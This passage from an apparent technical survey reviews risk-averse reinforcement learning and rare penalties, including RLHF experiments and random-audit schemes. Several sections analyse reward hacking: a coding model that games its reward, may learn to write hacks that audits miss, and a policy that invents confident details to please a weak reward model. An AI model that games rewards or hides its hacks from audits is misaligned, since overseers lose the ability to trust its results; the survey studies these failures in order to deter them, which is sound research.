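The remedy has two parts. First, training starts by maximizing the average return and gradually becomes risk-averse. The risk level falls linearly from 1 to α over the first 80% of training and then stays constant. In the maze, where training lasts 250 updates, the level is about 0.53 after 100 updates and reaches 0.05 after 200. Early on, nearly every episode counts toward the update, including those that reach the target by the long route.

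Second, a sampler makes the training conditions harder. After each batch, it shifts the guard's probability and average charge towards the values seen in the worst episodes. A fifth of each batch still comes from the original conditions, in case the source of danger changes as the agent learns. Once the agent avoids the guard, the charge no longer affects its return, and the sampler drifts back to the original settings.

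Neither part worked alone in the maze. With only the gradual schedule, the agent settled on the short route and had stopped trying the long one by the time the objective became risk-averse. With only the sampler, the agent still failed to learn from successful episodes. Starting from a risk-neutral policy didn't help either, since that policy already favoured the short route.

The reason the sampler preserves caution is less clear. Importance weights correct for the extra guards, and if the weights were exact, oversampling would not change the average update, which is risk-neutral at the start of training. But Greenberg and colleagues limit the weights to between 1/5 and 5, so a high-penalty guard whose weight should be below 1/5 gets a weight of 1/5. Some of the agent's caution may come from this limit.

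| Training method in the maze | Average return | CVaR, α = 0.05 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Risk-neutral policy gradient | 4 | -63 |
| Risk-neutral QR-DQN | 3 | -73 |
| Plain CVaR policy gradient | -32 | -32 |
| QR-DQN, CVaR in training and use | -32 | -32 |
| Gradual caution with sampler | 2 | -7 |

Plain CVaR training improved the tail return from -63 to -32, but only because the agent abandoned the task. The combined method improved the tail return by 56 points and lowered the average return by 2. The distributional learner failed in the same way as the policy gradient, so blindness to success isn't specific to one estimator.

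### Following a car and allocating servers

In the second task, an agent follows an erratic car for 30 seconds, as closely as it can without a collision. The leading car picks a new action 20 times per episode and brakes hard with probability 0.2% each time, so about 4% of episodes contain an emergency stop. At α = 0.01, the combined method cut the CVaR of the cost by 28% compared with the baselines and had none of the risk-neutral agent's rare collisions. Plain CVaR training produced an overly cautious agent, which kept so far behind the leader that even its CVaR was worse than the risk-neutral agent's.

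The third task has penalties about as rare as the 1% audit in the running example. An agent rents servers to handle user requests over one hour, and a sudden peak doubles the load about once in 72 episodes. The risk-neutral agent kept four servers by default and added more when a peak came. Plain CVaR training always kept eight servers running. The combined method kept five and added more as needed.

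The combined method's CVaR cost was 44% lower than the risk-neutral agent's and 17% lower than that of plain CVaR training. Its average cost was 7% higher than the risk-neutral agent's and 33% lower than that of plain CVaR training. These figures imply that plain CVaR training cut the CVaR cost by about a third relative to risk-neutral training but raised the average cost by about 60%. Much of that increase was unnecessary, since the combined method did better on both measures.

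The sampler had trouble here because it could raise the number of peaks only by raising their probability at every moment, so it couldn't guarantee exactly one peak per episode. It failed altogether with one choice of settings but worked with the others. Like other methods that deliberately produce rare events, it also needs control over the source of danger.

### Fitting a curve to the far tail

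Extreme value methods try to learn more from the bad outcomes already in the data. They rely on a theorem by Pickands, Balkema and de Haan. For a wide class of distributions, the amount x by which a loss exceeds a high threshold approximately follows a generalized Pareto distribution,

P(excess ≤ x) = 1 - (1 + ξx/σ)^(-1/ξ).

The scale σ stretches the curve, and the shape ξ determines how thick the tail is. Losses have no upper limit if ξ is positive and a finite maximum if it is negative. A learner can fit these two parameters to moderately bad outcomes and extrapolate to worse ones.

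*Extreme Risk Mitigation in Reinforcement Learning using Extreme Value Theory* (Somavaji NS, Wang and colleagues, 2023) applies extreme value theory to a distributional learner. A network estimates the quantiles of the return, and the method fits a curve to the worst 4% of the estimated distribution for each state and action. It draws 96% of the targets for the next update from the network's quantiles and 4% from the curve. The policy then maximises CVaR at α = 0.05.

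In their tests, a violation only sometimes brings a penalty. In HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, each step above a speed limit has a 5% chance of a penalty of 50. In Hopper and Walker2d, the limit applies to the robot's angle, and in two navigation tasks the penalty applies inside marked hazards. The table compares their method with three other CVaR learners that don't fit a curve.

| Task | Penalty probability per step | Violating steps, curve method | Violating steps, baselines | Total reward, curve method | Total reward, baselines |
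|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| HalfCheetah | 5% | 2.9% | 17–41% | 1,502 | 638–1,522 |
| Hopper | 5% | 3.7% | 11–56% | 257 | 272–374 |
| Walker2d | 5% | 3.0% | 15–20% | 173 | 190–588 |
| One large hazard | 5% | 0% | 11–18% | 5.7 | 4.2–5.6 |
| Several small hazards | 3% | 2.6% | 13–22% | 5.6 | 4.9–5.5 |

The curve method violated the limits much less often in every task. In HalfCheetah and the navigation tasks this reduced reward little or not at all, but in Walker2d the method earned less than a third as much as the best baseline. The results are averages over five trained agents, and some of the differences in reward are small compared with the variation between agents.

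Somavaji NS and colleagues also varied the penalty probability in HalfCheetah. At 3%, 5% and 10%, the curve method exceeded the speed limit in 6.4%, 2.9% and 1.1% of steps, with total rewards of 1,413, 1,502 and 1,161. One of the baselines exceeded it in 30%, 41% and 14% of steps and earned 848, 837 and 366. The expected penalty per speeding step rose with the probability, from 1.5 to 5, so these runs don't separate the effect of rarity from that of a larger expected penalty. The experiments also don't include a risk-neutral learner, which would show how much maximizing the average return alone deters speeding.

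The learned distributions matched the agents' actual returns more closely than the baselines' did. In HalfCheetah, the average gap between the two was 15, compared with 38 to 58 for the baselines. The agents' caution may explain part of the difference, because an agent that rarely risks a penalty has a narrower range of returns to predict.

### When the curve is wrong

The fit depends on where the tail begins. When Somavaji NS and colleagues fitted the curve to the worst 10% of returns in HalfCheetah instead of the worst 4%, the share of speeding steps rose from 2.9% to 35% and the total reward fell from 1,502 to 947, yet the reported CVaR improved from 157 to 184. They compute CVaR from the learned distribution, so a badly fitted tail can make a policy look safer than it is.

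A method can also be too cautious. In another HalfCheetah test, every speeding step drew a small random penalty, so there was no rare, severe penalty to avoid. The curve method still sped least often, in 0.9% of steps, but it had the lowest total reward of the four methods (1,301, compared with 1,658 to 1,912 for the others) and the lowest CVaR (116, compared with 125 to 210).

In *Catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning with extreme-value-theory-based policy gradients*, Davar, Godin and Garrido (2024) describe a trade-off in choosing the threshold, since a low one includes ordinary outcomes that the curve doesn't fit and a high one leaves too few outcomes for a stable fit. Their method tests how well the curve fits above each of 20 thresholds and uses the plain average of the worst outcomes if none fits. It also caps the estimated shape parameter ξ at 0.9, because CVaR becomes infinite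 as ξ reaches 1.

The first test of the curve method drew costs from a generalized Pareto distribution, so the curve had exactly the right form by design. The policy had a single parameter, and the objective was the average of the worst 0.2% of costs, which is only four costs in each batch of 2,000 samples. The curve method approached the best parameter faster than plain averaging, and its advantage grew as the tail got thicker.

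In their setup, the CVaR of the cost is also sensitive to the shape ξ. At the best parameter, their formula gives a CVaR of about 95 for ξ = 0.4, 344 for ξ = 0.6 and 1,801 for ξ = 0.8. A learner that estimated ξ as 0.8 when it was 0.6, but had the scale right, would overestimate the risk about fivefold.

The second, more realistic test simulated a financial institution that has sold a stock option and chooses how much of its exposure to cover with other options to limit the worst 0.1% of losses. A brute-force search found that covering about 60% was best. The curve method came closer to this than plain averaging, especially with 1,000 simulated paths per batch, where plain averaging relies on a single loss. Neither method reached the optimum, and Davar and colleagues attribute the remaining error to bias in finite samples. Their algorithm simulates a separate batch for each policy parameter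 at every update, so it is unsuitable for large neural networks.

The theory is a poor match for audits. The theorem excludes distributions whose worst value has positive probability, such as a return of -49 with probability 1%. Before the first catch, the fitted curve can also rule out the fine of 50 altogether. If ordinary failures have returns spread evenly down to -1, the correct fit has ξ = -1, and the curve ends at -1. A test of fit wouldn't reveal the error, because the curve matches the outcomes seen so far. Extrapolation works when extreme losses come from the same process as moderate ones, but an audit is a separate event with a penalty that the trainer chose.

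### Learning from the other episodes

Since 2024, several methods have tried to overcome blindness to success without control of the environment. Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *A Simple Mixture Policy Parameterization for Improving Sample Efficiency of CVaR Optimization*, combine two policies:

π(a|s) = w(s) π′(a|s) + (1 - w(s)) πⁿ(a|s).

Here πⁿ is a risk-neutral policy, π′ is an adjustable one, and w(s) is the weight on the adjustable policy in state s. The risk-neutral policy learns from every stored episode, including successful ones that would otherwise go unused. It also helps the agent reach the goal early in training, so the tail of the return distribution is no longer flat. CVaR training then only has to change the agent's behaviour where the risk arises.

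In a modified maze, the mixture learned the safe route, but plain CVaR training did not. Luo and colleagues gave the mixture the risk-neutral solution in advance, so this result is weaker evidence about learning from scratch. In LunarLander, where a spacecraft has to land safely, they added large random rewards with an average of zero to landings on the right side. The mixture matched the average return of a risk-neutral learner and landed on the left more often. In two walking-robot tasks, it moved away from a region with noisy rewards, whereas plain CVaR training barely left the starting point. These experiments mostly measure how often the agent takes the safer option, so they give only indirect evidence of how much the worst returns improve.

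The mixture suits tasks where a cautious agent and a risk-neutral one should usually act alike. Luo and colleagues leave open how to handle other tasks. They also found that training the risk-neutral network before the cautious policy often produced a worse cautious policy than training the two together.

*Return Capping* (Mead and colleagues, 2025) proposes the capped objective from the previous section, min(R, b), which keeps every episode in the update. Ideally, the cap b is the α-quantile of returns under the best CVaR policy. In the Guarded Maze, an episode that took the long route would then score higher than one that ended at -32, so success would affect the update. A short crossing that happened to avoid the guard would get no credit above the cap, while a low return from meeting the guard would count in full.

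The learner has to estimate this quantile during training. If it estimated the cap from early batches with a flat tail, the cap would be -32, every episode would count as -32, and the learner would again have no way to distinguish better episodes from worse ones. Setting a minimum value for the cap avoids this. *Return Capping* reports significant improvements over plain CVaR training in several environments, but in some of them the results are sensitive to the minimum.

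Luo and Delage compared capping and mixtures with their own method, which adds the average of the tail quantiles to CVaR. The quantile part learns from whole batches, which addresses both wasted episodes and flat tails. Each update used only 20 episodes, so in their maze, with α = 0.1, the threshold is the second-worst return and at most one episode can affect a plain CVaR update.

Plain CVaR training again failed in the maze. Capping reached high average returns, but in some runs it didn't settle on the safe route, even though Luo and Delage supplied the correct cap. Their own method quickly settled on the safe route. In LunarLander, it was the only method to land on the safe side almost every time, and it had the highest CVaR at α = 0.2 and a slightly higher average return than capping. The mixture improved only marginally on plain CVaR training there. In a pole-balancing task, plain CVaR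 training learned slowly but avoided the noisy region well. Capping reached a high average return faster but didn't avoid the region consistently. The quantile method achieved both a high average return and a high CVaR.

These comparisons cover ten runs per method and three fairly simple tasks. Luo and Delage ran the competing methods under the same conditions, which differ from those in the original papers, so the rankings may not hold elsewhere. They also haven't proved that their updates reach the best policy from an arbitrary starting point.

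The main obstacle to using exponential utility has been that exp(-βR) is numerically unstable. *Risk-Sensitive Exponential Actor Critic* addresses this by training the network to estimate the logarithm of the average of exp(-βR), rather than the average itself, and by rescaling and clipping the updates. In CartPole, another pole-balancing task, this method learned a good policy at all four values of the risk parameter tested, while estimating the average directly did so at only one.

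CartPole responds deterministically to actions, so this test concerns stability, not the trade-off between average and tail returns. In riskier versions of walking-robot tasks, the method learned risk-averse policies with high average returns. Clipping, like other limits on step size, may be a disadvantage when the penalty is very rare.

### How these penalties differ from sparse audits

Most of the penalties in these experiments are easy to find. A batch of 400 maze episodes contains about 80 with a guard. A robot that speeds for 100 steps has a 95% chance of at least one penalty if the rate is 3% per step, and a 99.4% chance if it is 5%. By contrast, the 512 rollouts in the previous section's batch example contained an average of 0.5 catches. The server task comes closest to that rarity, with five or six peaks per 400 episodes, and even there the sampler added extra peaks.

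High scores on both average and tail are easier to obtain in the noisy mazes and landing sites than in the running example, because avoiding the risk sacrifices less average return. In the maze of Luo and colleagues, one visit in 20 to the risky square lowers the return by about 50 or more, but an equal share of visits raises it by a similar amount. The average effect is close to zero, so avoiding the square only takes an agent a few extra steps. In the running example, a learner that avoids an audit gives up an average return of 0.5, half of what a successful hack earns. Luo and Delage left out two of the walking-robot tasks because agents could earn high returns by wandering near the start, which made caution hard to identify. They describe the design of good tests for risk aversion as a research problem in its own right.

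The guard, the speed check and the noisy square also respond to what an agent does, and the agent can't deceive them. A language model that games its reward might learn to write hacks that the fuller check misses, which would lower the audit's catch rate. Halving that rate from 1% to 0.5% raises the value of gaming by 0.25 for a risk-neutral learner and by 5 under CVaR at α = 0.05. For a policy that still games some of the time, CVaR makes the incentive to hide hacks about 20 times as strong. If the policy learned to evade nine in ten of the audits that would have caught it, the catch rate would fall from 1% to 0.1%, and CVaR would no longer favour honest work.

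## Experiments on rare bad outputs of language models

Most penalties in the control tasks turn up in every batch, but a language model may give its worst answers only once in thousands of responses. Researchers have mostly tested risk-averse training on such answers in reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. In RLHF, people compare pairs of responses, and a neural network called a reward model learns to predict which response they prefer. Reinforcement learning then makes responses with high predicted scores more likely. The return of a response y to a prompt x is usually

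G(x, y) = r(x, y) - k log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)),

where r is the reward model's score, π is the current model and π₀ is the model before this stage of training. The second term is a drift penalty of strength k. It lowers the return of responses that the current model gives more readily than the original did, which helps to keep the language fluent and varied.

A CVaR learner computes CVaR from this return. Unlike an audit, the reward model scores every response, so a bad response gets a low score whenever the language model samples it.

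### Training on the worst of the batch

*Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues, 2025) applied CVaR to the language models GPT-2 (2019, 117 million parameters) and GPT-J (2021, 6 billion parameters). In one task, the model continued film reviews and earned reward for a positive tone. In two others, it continued online comments or web text and earned reward for avoiding toxic language.

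At each step, the model responds to a batch of prompts, and the algorithm updates it using only the responses with the lowest returns. The share of responses it uses shrinks gradually from the whole batch to α, as in the schedule of Greenberg and colleagues. The starting model had already been trained on positive or non-toxic examples, so good responses were common from the start.

The table gives average scores on the most negative or toxic prompts, where higher is better.

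| Task and model | Before fine-tuning | Ordinary RLHF | Risk-averse RLHF |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Film reviews, GPT-2 | -2.61 | -1.16 | -0.44 |
| Online comments, GPT-2 | 0.35 | 1.69 | 2.06 |
| Web text, GPT-2 | 1.66 | 2.56 | 2.83 |
| Film reviews, GPT-J | -2.67 | -1.51 | -1.11 |

Risk-averse training scored highest each time, but the evidence is weak. The GPT-J result comes from one training run. For GPT-2 on film reviews, the two methods differ by 0.72, and the standard deviations over three runs are 0.37 and 0.51.

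Lowering α from 0.4 to 0.2 raised the average score on 5,000 test samples of film reviews from 1.57 to 1.76. However, the average return during training, which includes the drift penalty, was lower than under ordinary RLHF. The language also got slightly worse. Perplexity, which is higher when a model assigns lower probability to real text, was 47.4 under risk-averse RLHF, compared with 44.3 under ordinary RLHF.

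These results concern hard prompts more than rare bad responses. The algorithm ranks responses to different prompts against each other, so the lowest returns mostly come from hostile prompts. The test also selects the worst prompts and averages over the responses to them. A model that gave a disastrous answer to one ordinary prompt in a thousand could still score well in the table.

### Bad responses and bad prompts

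Liu and colleagues average per-prompt CVaR across prompts, which measures a different risk from CVaR over all responses pooled together. Suppose a model answers 1,000 equally common prompts, and every response returns 1 except those to one prompt, which always return -50. At α = 0.05, pooled CVaR is -0.02, while the average of the per-prompt values is 0.95.

If the same number of bad responses is spread evenly, so that every prompt has a 0.1% chance of producing one, pooled CVaR is still -0.02, but the average per-prompt CVaR drops from 0.95 to -0.02. Per-prompt CVaR therefore gives extra weight to rare bad responses to a prompt, but not to a prompt that always produces bad responses.

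In *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026) train a model against an opponent, using the probability that people prefer the model's response as the payoff. Their training objective can apply risk aversion separately to prompts, to the model's responses, to groups such as annotators, and to the opponent's responses. In their theory, risk aversion over groups or opponents changes the policy that training aims for, while risk aversion over prompts or the model's responses only affects how training reaches that policy. They report better safety scores with no statistically significant drop in the average rate at which people prefer the model's answers.

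Per-prompt CVaR also has the small-group problem described earlier, since at α = 0.05 a group of eight responses contains only 0.4 tail responses on average. Updating on the worst of the eight would effectively raise the risk level α to 0.125. The threshold network of Liu and colleagues helps because it learns from all prompts together, but the policy still needs to sample a response below the threshold. Liu and colleagues trained with risk levels from 0.1 to 0.9.

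Their main contribution is a single model whose risk level the user can choose after training. The model has five sets of adjustments to some of its parameters, and a small network converts α into a mixture of them. This adds about 1% to the number of parameters and 8% to the training time. The main experiments used the 70-million-parameter model Pythia-70M, and the table shows its CVaR at two risk levels. The two fixed-α models used the method of Chaudhary and colleagues.

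| Training | Harmlessness, α = 0.2 | Harmlessness, α = 0.8 | Sentiment, α = 0.2 | Sentiment, α = 0.8 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | -2.83 | -2.38 | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| Fixed α = 0.1 | 8.48 | 9.14 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Fixed α = 0.9 | 5.57 | 8.74 | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| One model for all levels | 8.54 | 9.19 | 0.67 | 0.90 |

CVaR at α = 0.8 is close to the ordinary average, so those columns indicate how much training for caution lowers average performance. On sentiment, the model trained at α = 0.1 scored 0.10 lower than the one trained at 0.9, but the standard deviations over five runs were about 0.25. On harmlessness, the more cautious model scored higher even on this near-average measure. But the harmlessness score doesn't measure helpfulness, so it wouldn't show whether a model had become safe by refusing too much.

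The adjustable model performed almost as well as separate models trained for each test level. Specifying the level of caution in the untrained model's prompt worked much worse, with a harmlessness CVaR of only 0.98 at α = 0.2.

### Finding outputs that the model no longer samples

All of these methods learn from responses that the current model produces. Training directly lowers the probability of a bad response only when the model samples it, so progress slows as bad responses become rarer. In a simple case with one bad response and a separate adjustable score for each response, the log-probability of the bad response falls at a rate proportional to its probability. Lowering that probability from 1% to 0.1% therefore takes about ten times as many samples as lowering it from 10% to 1%.

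Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, tackle this with a method called RePULSe. It trains a second language model to propose bad responses by sampling from

σ(y|x) ∝ π(y|x) exp(-β r(x, y)).

This is the pessimistic reweighting behind exponential utility. It favours low-reward responses, especially those that the main model is still relatively likely to give. Suppose the main model gives a response with reward -7 once in 100,000 times and a response with reward 3 otherwise. At β = 1, the bad response has a probability of about 18% under σ, so the second model would give it nearly one time in five if it learned σ exactly.

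At each training step, the second model samples several responses to each prompt. The algorithm weights each response by the ratio of its probability under σ to its probability under the second model, which corrects for the second model's errors. It then uses the weighted samples to bring the second model closer to σ. The main model also samples responses, and its update combines the ordinary policy gradient on those responses with a term that lowers the log-probability of the second model's weighted samples.

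Zhao and colleagues train the second model to produce many kinds of bad response, even if some of its samples are harmless. If it produced only one kind, training would not directly correct the others.

In a small test, Zhao and colleagues had DistilGPT2, a compact version of GPT-2, complete the prompt "This man is a" with at most two tokens (words or parts of words). A toxicity classifier supplied the reward, and a completion counted as bad if it contained a token from a list of mostly swear words. Because the completions were so short, the researchers could calculate the total probability of bad ones instead of estimating it from samples. Standard methods lowered this probability quickly at first and then made little progress. Their own method, RePULSe, kept lowering it throughout training and ended at a much lower level, with nearly the same average reward.

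That average reward measured only the absence of toxicity, and the trained model typically produced phrases such as "member member". With a strong drift penalty, it produced sensible completions such as "college professor".

Two larger experiments used 20,000 training prompts, some of them written to provoke harmful answers. In one, a model with 135 million parameters wrote responses of up to 20 tokens. In the other, a Llama model with 1 billion parameters wrote up to 100. Most rewards for the smaller model lay between -5 and 5, and a response counted as bad if its reward was below -5. Rewards for the larger model usually ranged from -10 to 10, and the threshold was -7. In both experiments, RePULSe achieved a better combination of average return and bad-response rate than the alternatives when bad responses were very rare.

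Zhao and colleagues found similar results when they used CVaR as the measure, averaging the worst 0.01% of responses for the smaller model and the worst 0.3% for the larger. These fractions are much smaller than those in the other fine-tuning experiments. With 50,000 test responses, the worst 0.01% is five responses per trained model, although the results average over ten training runs.

RePULSe also seemed to make the models harder to attack. Zhao and colleagues used an automatic method to find a short string of text that provokes a harmful answer when added to a prompt. Fewer of these attacks succeeded against models trained with RePULSe, but the test covered only ten prompts.

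### Better weights or better samples

RePULSe both penalises bad responses more heavily and samples them more often. To see which matters, suppose the main model itself supplied the samples for the extra term. The average update would then equal that of ordinary training with the transformed reward

r - (c/Z) exp(-βr),

where c is the strength of the extra term and Z is the average of exp(-βr) over the main model's responses to the prompt. A trainer could therefore get the same average update by changing the reward. The learned second model can still improve on this in practice, because a batch from the main model may contain no bad responses at all.

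Zhao and colleagues tested two alternatives to RePULSe. One was ordinary training with a transformed reward that used a constant in place of c/Z. The other kept RePULSe's extra term but drew its samples from the main model. RePULSe did better than both when bad responses were very rare, which suggests that much of its benefit comes from better samples.

RePULSe draws two sets of samples per step, so its main model received only half as many updates as the alternatives in the comparison. It kept an advantage because the models had nearly stopped improving by then, and the advantage was larger when all methods had the same number of updates. In settings where training converged more slowly, RePULSe fell well behind alternatives that had twice as many updates.

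Zhao and colleagues also tried a variant that failed, an ordinary policy gradient on the low-reward samples with their average reward as the baseline. The least bad of these responses scored above the baseline, so training made them more likely, and the model quickly learned to give bad answers that weren't quite the worst. The method of Chaudhary and colleagues has a similar weakness in principle, because its baseline comes from a network trained on the selected responses. The problem is probably less serious because they keep the worst 20% to 40% of a batch, which still includes many acceptable responses.

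The method is harder to apply to audits, because it needs a reward model that recognises any bad response the second model proposes. In the running example, every hack returns 1 until an audit catches one, while honest work returns 0. The second model would therefore learn to propose honest work, and the main model would learn to avoid it. The trainer would have to audit the second model's samples and catch some hacks early for the second model to learn from. After that, the second model could direct a limited number of audits towards likely hacks.

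Zhao and colleagues expect a similar difficulty with well-trained models, which may produce too few bad responses for the second model to learn from. They also warn that a capable second model could do damage if someone stole or released it, because it is trained to be harmful.

### Discovering a rare right action

A good alternative can also be too rare to learn. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) studied this with small language models trained from scratch on 9 million puzzle games. In a typical puzzle, a key opens a chest 80% of the time, but in 5% of cases the lock has changed and only another tool, such as a hammer, will work. After two failures with the key, the probability that the lock has changed is 57%, so the model should switch tools.

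The researchers controlled how often the games showed this switch, from one in 23 of the relevant decisions to one in 23,000. They then trained the models with GRPO, leaving out the division by the standard deviation. A group of attempts at one puzzle can teach the switch only if at least one attempt switches and wins. If a single attempt does so with probability q, a group of N attempts succeeds with probability

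1 - (1 - q)^N.

Adding this up over all groups in a run gives the expected number of successful groups, which the researchers could calculate before reinforcement learning began. Across 400 runs, the chance of learning the switch was about one in ten with 10 expected successful groups, one in two with about 35, and about nine in ten with 80.

Most runs learned the switch for all nine test rules or for none. In one set of 210 runs, 138 learned it for none, 53 for all nine and 19 for some. When the switch was too rare to learn, training reduced its small initial probability by between a quarter and a half.

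The number of groups with at least one success predicted the outcome better than the number of successful attempts. With 102,400 attempts in total, nine of ten runs learned the switch when the attempts were in groups of 4, but only one of ten did with groups of 256. A second success in a group adds little. More training could also help runs learn a rare action. When the switch appeared in one of 232 decisions, no run learned it with the original amount of training, but 15 of 20 did with four or eight times as much.

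This matters for a coding model that has learned to game its reward and must discover how to solve the problem. Suppose one attempt in 1,000 is a correct, honest solution and the trainer uses groups of 16. A run of 40 steps with 256 responses each contains 640 groups, of which about 10 would include an honest solution. Reaching 35 such groups would take about 35,000 responses. The threshold will be different for real coding tasks, since Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues used a simple artificial world and models with at most 85 million parameters. There, dividing advantages by the standard deviation, as standard GRPO does, raised the threshold by about half.

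A coding model may need even more groups than this. An honest solution and a successful hack earn the same reward if both pass the test, so training shifts the model from hacks toward honest solutions only in groups where an audit catches a hack.

The experiments rewarded success and used no penalties, and there is reason to expect penalties to affect learning differently. Rewarding an action makes it more common, which produces more successes and can make learning accelerate, whereas penalising an action makes it less common, which produces fewer penalties and slows learning down, as in the experiments with RePULSe. The expected number of catches might still help to predict whether a penalty has any effect, but the threshold of 35 doesn't apply to penalties.

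### Risk-seeking objectives for exploration

Some researchers deliberately favour rare successes. Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models*, reverse the sign of β in exponential utility, which gives high returns extra weight. Their method, RS-GRPO, uses the advantage

A_i = (1/s) × (exp(s r_i) / mean of exp(s r_j) over the group - 1),

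where s is the strength of risk seeking. At s = 2, the only correct answer in a group of 16 gets an advantage of 2.14, compared with 0.94 when the trainer simply subtracts the mean. The only wrong answer in a group of 16 gets -0.43 instead of -0.94. Training therefore concentrates on problems that the model rarely solves and cares less about occasional failures on easy ones.

In a simple test with 100 actions, the policy started near an action worth 0.6, while the best action was worth 1. Ordinary training got stuck at 0.6, but training with s of at least 4 found the best action. Jiang and colleagues then trained five language models on mathematics. Compared with GRPO, RS-GRPO raised the share of problems solved at least once in 32 attempts by about 4 percentage points on average. Accuracy on a single attempt stayed about the same or improved by around 2 points. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on one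 training set, the share solved within 32 attempts rose from 45.3% to 48.3%, and single-attempt accuracy rose from 26.6% to 28.6%. RS-GRPO also made some mistakes on problems that the GRPO model had always solved.

Ren, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *RiskPO*, recommend risk aversion for the same purpose. They group questions into bundles of five, add up the scores in each bundle, give extra weight to the lowest 20% of bundle scores and ignore differences among the highest 20%. A model with 1.5 billion parameters trained this way averaged 46.7% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 40.4% for GRPO and 43.9% for the best competing method. When they reversed the objective to favour high-scoring bundles, the model's answers quickly lost variety, and its accuracy on another mathematics benchmark rose from 52% to only 54%, while the risk-averse version reached 56%.

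The two results conflict less than they appear to, because the methods apply risk to different things. Favouring the best responses to a single hard question strengthens the rare correct answer. When questions are bundled, low scores tend to come from the hard ones, so emphasising the worst bundles also directs training towards hard questions. The second approach depends on bundling. With one question per bundle, Ren and colleagues measured an average of 65.8% on two easier benchmarks, below GRPO's 66.6%, whereas bundles of five gave 68.3%.

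For rare penalties, however, risk seeking over responses works against risk aversion. With s = 2 in the running example, gaming is worth 0.995, almost as much as it would be without audits. Gaming would remain attractive until audits caught about 86% of hacks, and raising the fine above 50 would make almost no difference.

The same happens in a single group of eight honest responses and eight gamed ones, where an audit has caught one of the gamed responses. If the trainer only subtracts the mean reward, the advantages of the gamed responses add up to -21, so the update discourages gaming. With RS-GRPO at s = 2, they add up to +2.9 and the update encourages gaming, because no advantage can fall below -1/s, which is -0.5 here.

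Jiang and colleagues trained on correct and incorrect answers without large penalties, so their experiments don't test this conflict. A trainer who wants broader exploration could calculate the risk-seeking advantage from the task score alone and then subtract the audit penalty, which would preserve the penalty's size.

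## Experiments with random audits in language-model training

In the fine-tuning experiments described so far, a reward model scored every response, so each bad response in a batch lowered the return. Random audits check only some responses, so some bad ones go unpenalized. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang and colleagues held the expected penalty fixed and compared rare audits with severe penalties to frequent audits with mild ones in real training runs.

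### Three audit rates with the same expected fine

The policy is a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters that answers general requests. The proxy reward, used in training, is the score from a small reward model. The gold reward, used as the trusted score, is the average from two larger reward models. Both are in standard deviations, so subtracting gold from proxy gives the part of the proxy reward that isn't supported by quality. The small reward model can't check facts, but it gives higher scores to confident detail. After training on it without audits, the policy invented details when answering 97% of questions about nonexistent studies, laws and towns, up from 83% before training.

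An audit replaces a response's proxy reward with

R = gold reward - F × max(0, u - τ),

where u is the unbacked part of the proxy reward, F is the fine per unit, and τ is a tolerance that 90% of the original model's responses stay within. The three schemes audit 2%, 5% and 20% of responses, with F at 50, 20 and 5. In each case pF = 1, so a response that exceeds the tolerance by one unit loses one unit to fines on average. By Becker's argument, the three should deter equally.

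Gold reward is a poor measure of the result because the audits feed it into training. Wang and colleagues therefore had two other language models compare the trained policy's answers with the original model's on 300 prompts, and counted how often the trained policy's answer won. They also report the unbacked share of the proxy gain, which is 1 minus the ratio of the gain in gold reward to the gain in proxy reward.

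| Audits | Audit rate | F | Win rate | Unbacked share | Gold reward |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 0% | – | 0.666 | 0.41 | 1.67 |
| Rare, severe | 2% | 50 | 0.672 | 0.20 | 1.72 |
| Intermediate | 5% | 20 | 0.709 | 0.21 | 1.71 |
| Frequent, mild | 20% | 5 | 0.714 | 0.11 | 1.90 |
| Without a fine | 5% | 0 | 0.680 | 0.37 | 1.73 |
| Gold reward only | 100% | 0 | 0.757 | -0.26 | 2.24 |

The win rate rose by 0.039 for each tenfold increase in the audit rate, with a 95% interval from 0.016 to 0.065. The slope was nearly the same for each judge alone. Rare, severe audits did barely better than no audits.

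The gain was uneven, though, which a single slope doesn't show. Raising the audit rate from 2% to 5% added 3.7 percentage points, and raising it from 5% to 20% added only half a point. Each scheme had three runs, and results varied far more among the runs at 5% than within the other schemes, so it isn't clear exactly where more frequent audits stop helping.

### Weak deterrence or noisy updates

Rare, severe audits may have failed because they deterred too little, or because the occasional huge fine disrupted training. The unbacked share counts against the first explanation. At a 2% audit rate, it was half its level without audits and no higher than at 5%. Gold reward hardly changed, so the share fell because the policy's gain in proxy reward was roughly a quarter smaller. The policy had largely stopped doing what it was fined for, but it hadn't learned to write better answers.

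The number of responses per update supports the second explanation. Each step used 64 prompts with eight responses each. With a policy like the original model, a 2% audit rate gives about ten audits and one fine per step, while a 20% rate gives about a hundred audits and ten fines. Random variation in the number of fines alone gives the penalty's contribution to one update a relative error of about 100% at the 2% rate and 30% at the 20% rate.

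Wang and colleagues calculated each response's advantage by subtracting the average reward of the other seven responses to the same prompt, without dividing by the standard deviation. The lowest advantage was -28.7 with a 2% audit rate, -7.5 with a 20% rate, and -1.3 without audits. If one response falls 28.7 below seven equal ones, each of those seven gets an advantage of +4.1, about three times the size of the lowest advantage without audits. Some of the seven may be gaming too. These updates cancel out over many steps if the algorithm applies them in full, but the policy has already changed by then.

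Some runs used audits without a fine, to test a third possibility, that audits help simply because they replace some proxy scores with gold scores. At a 5% audit rate, audits without a fine raised the win rate by 0.014, and adding the fine raised it by a further 0.029, about two thirds of the total improvement. There were no runs without a fine at 20%, where audits replace four times as many proxy scores. Training on gold reward alone gave the highest win rate, so part of the advantage of frequent audits probably comes from the gold scores rather than deterrence.

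Noise explains the result at the 2% audit rate better than weak deterrence does, but these runs aren't conclusive. Wang and colleagues didn't try a 2% audit rate with a much larger batch, which would have reduced the noise without changing the expected fine.

### Why GRPO caps a lone fine

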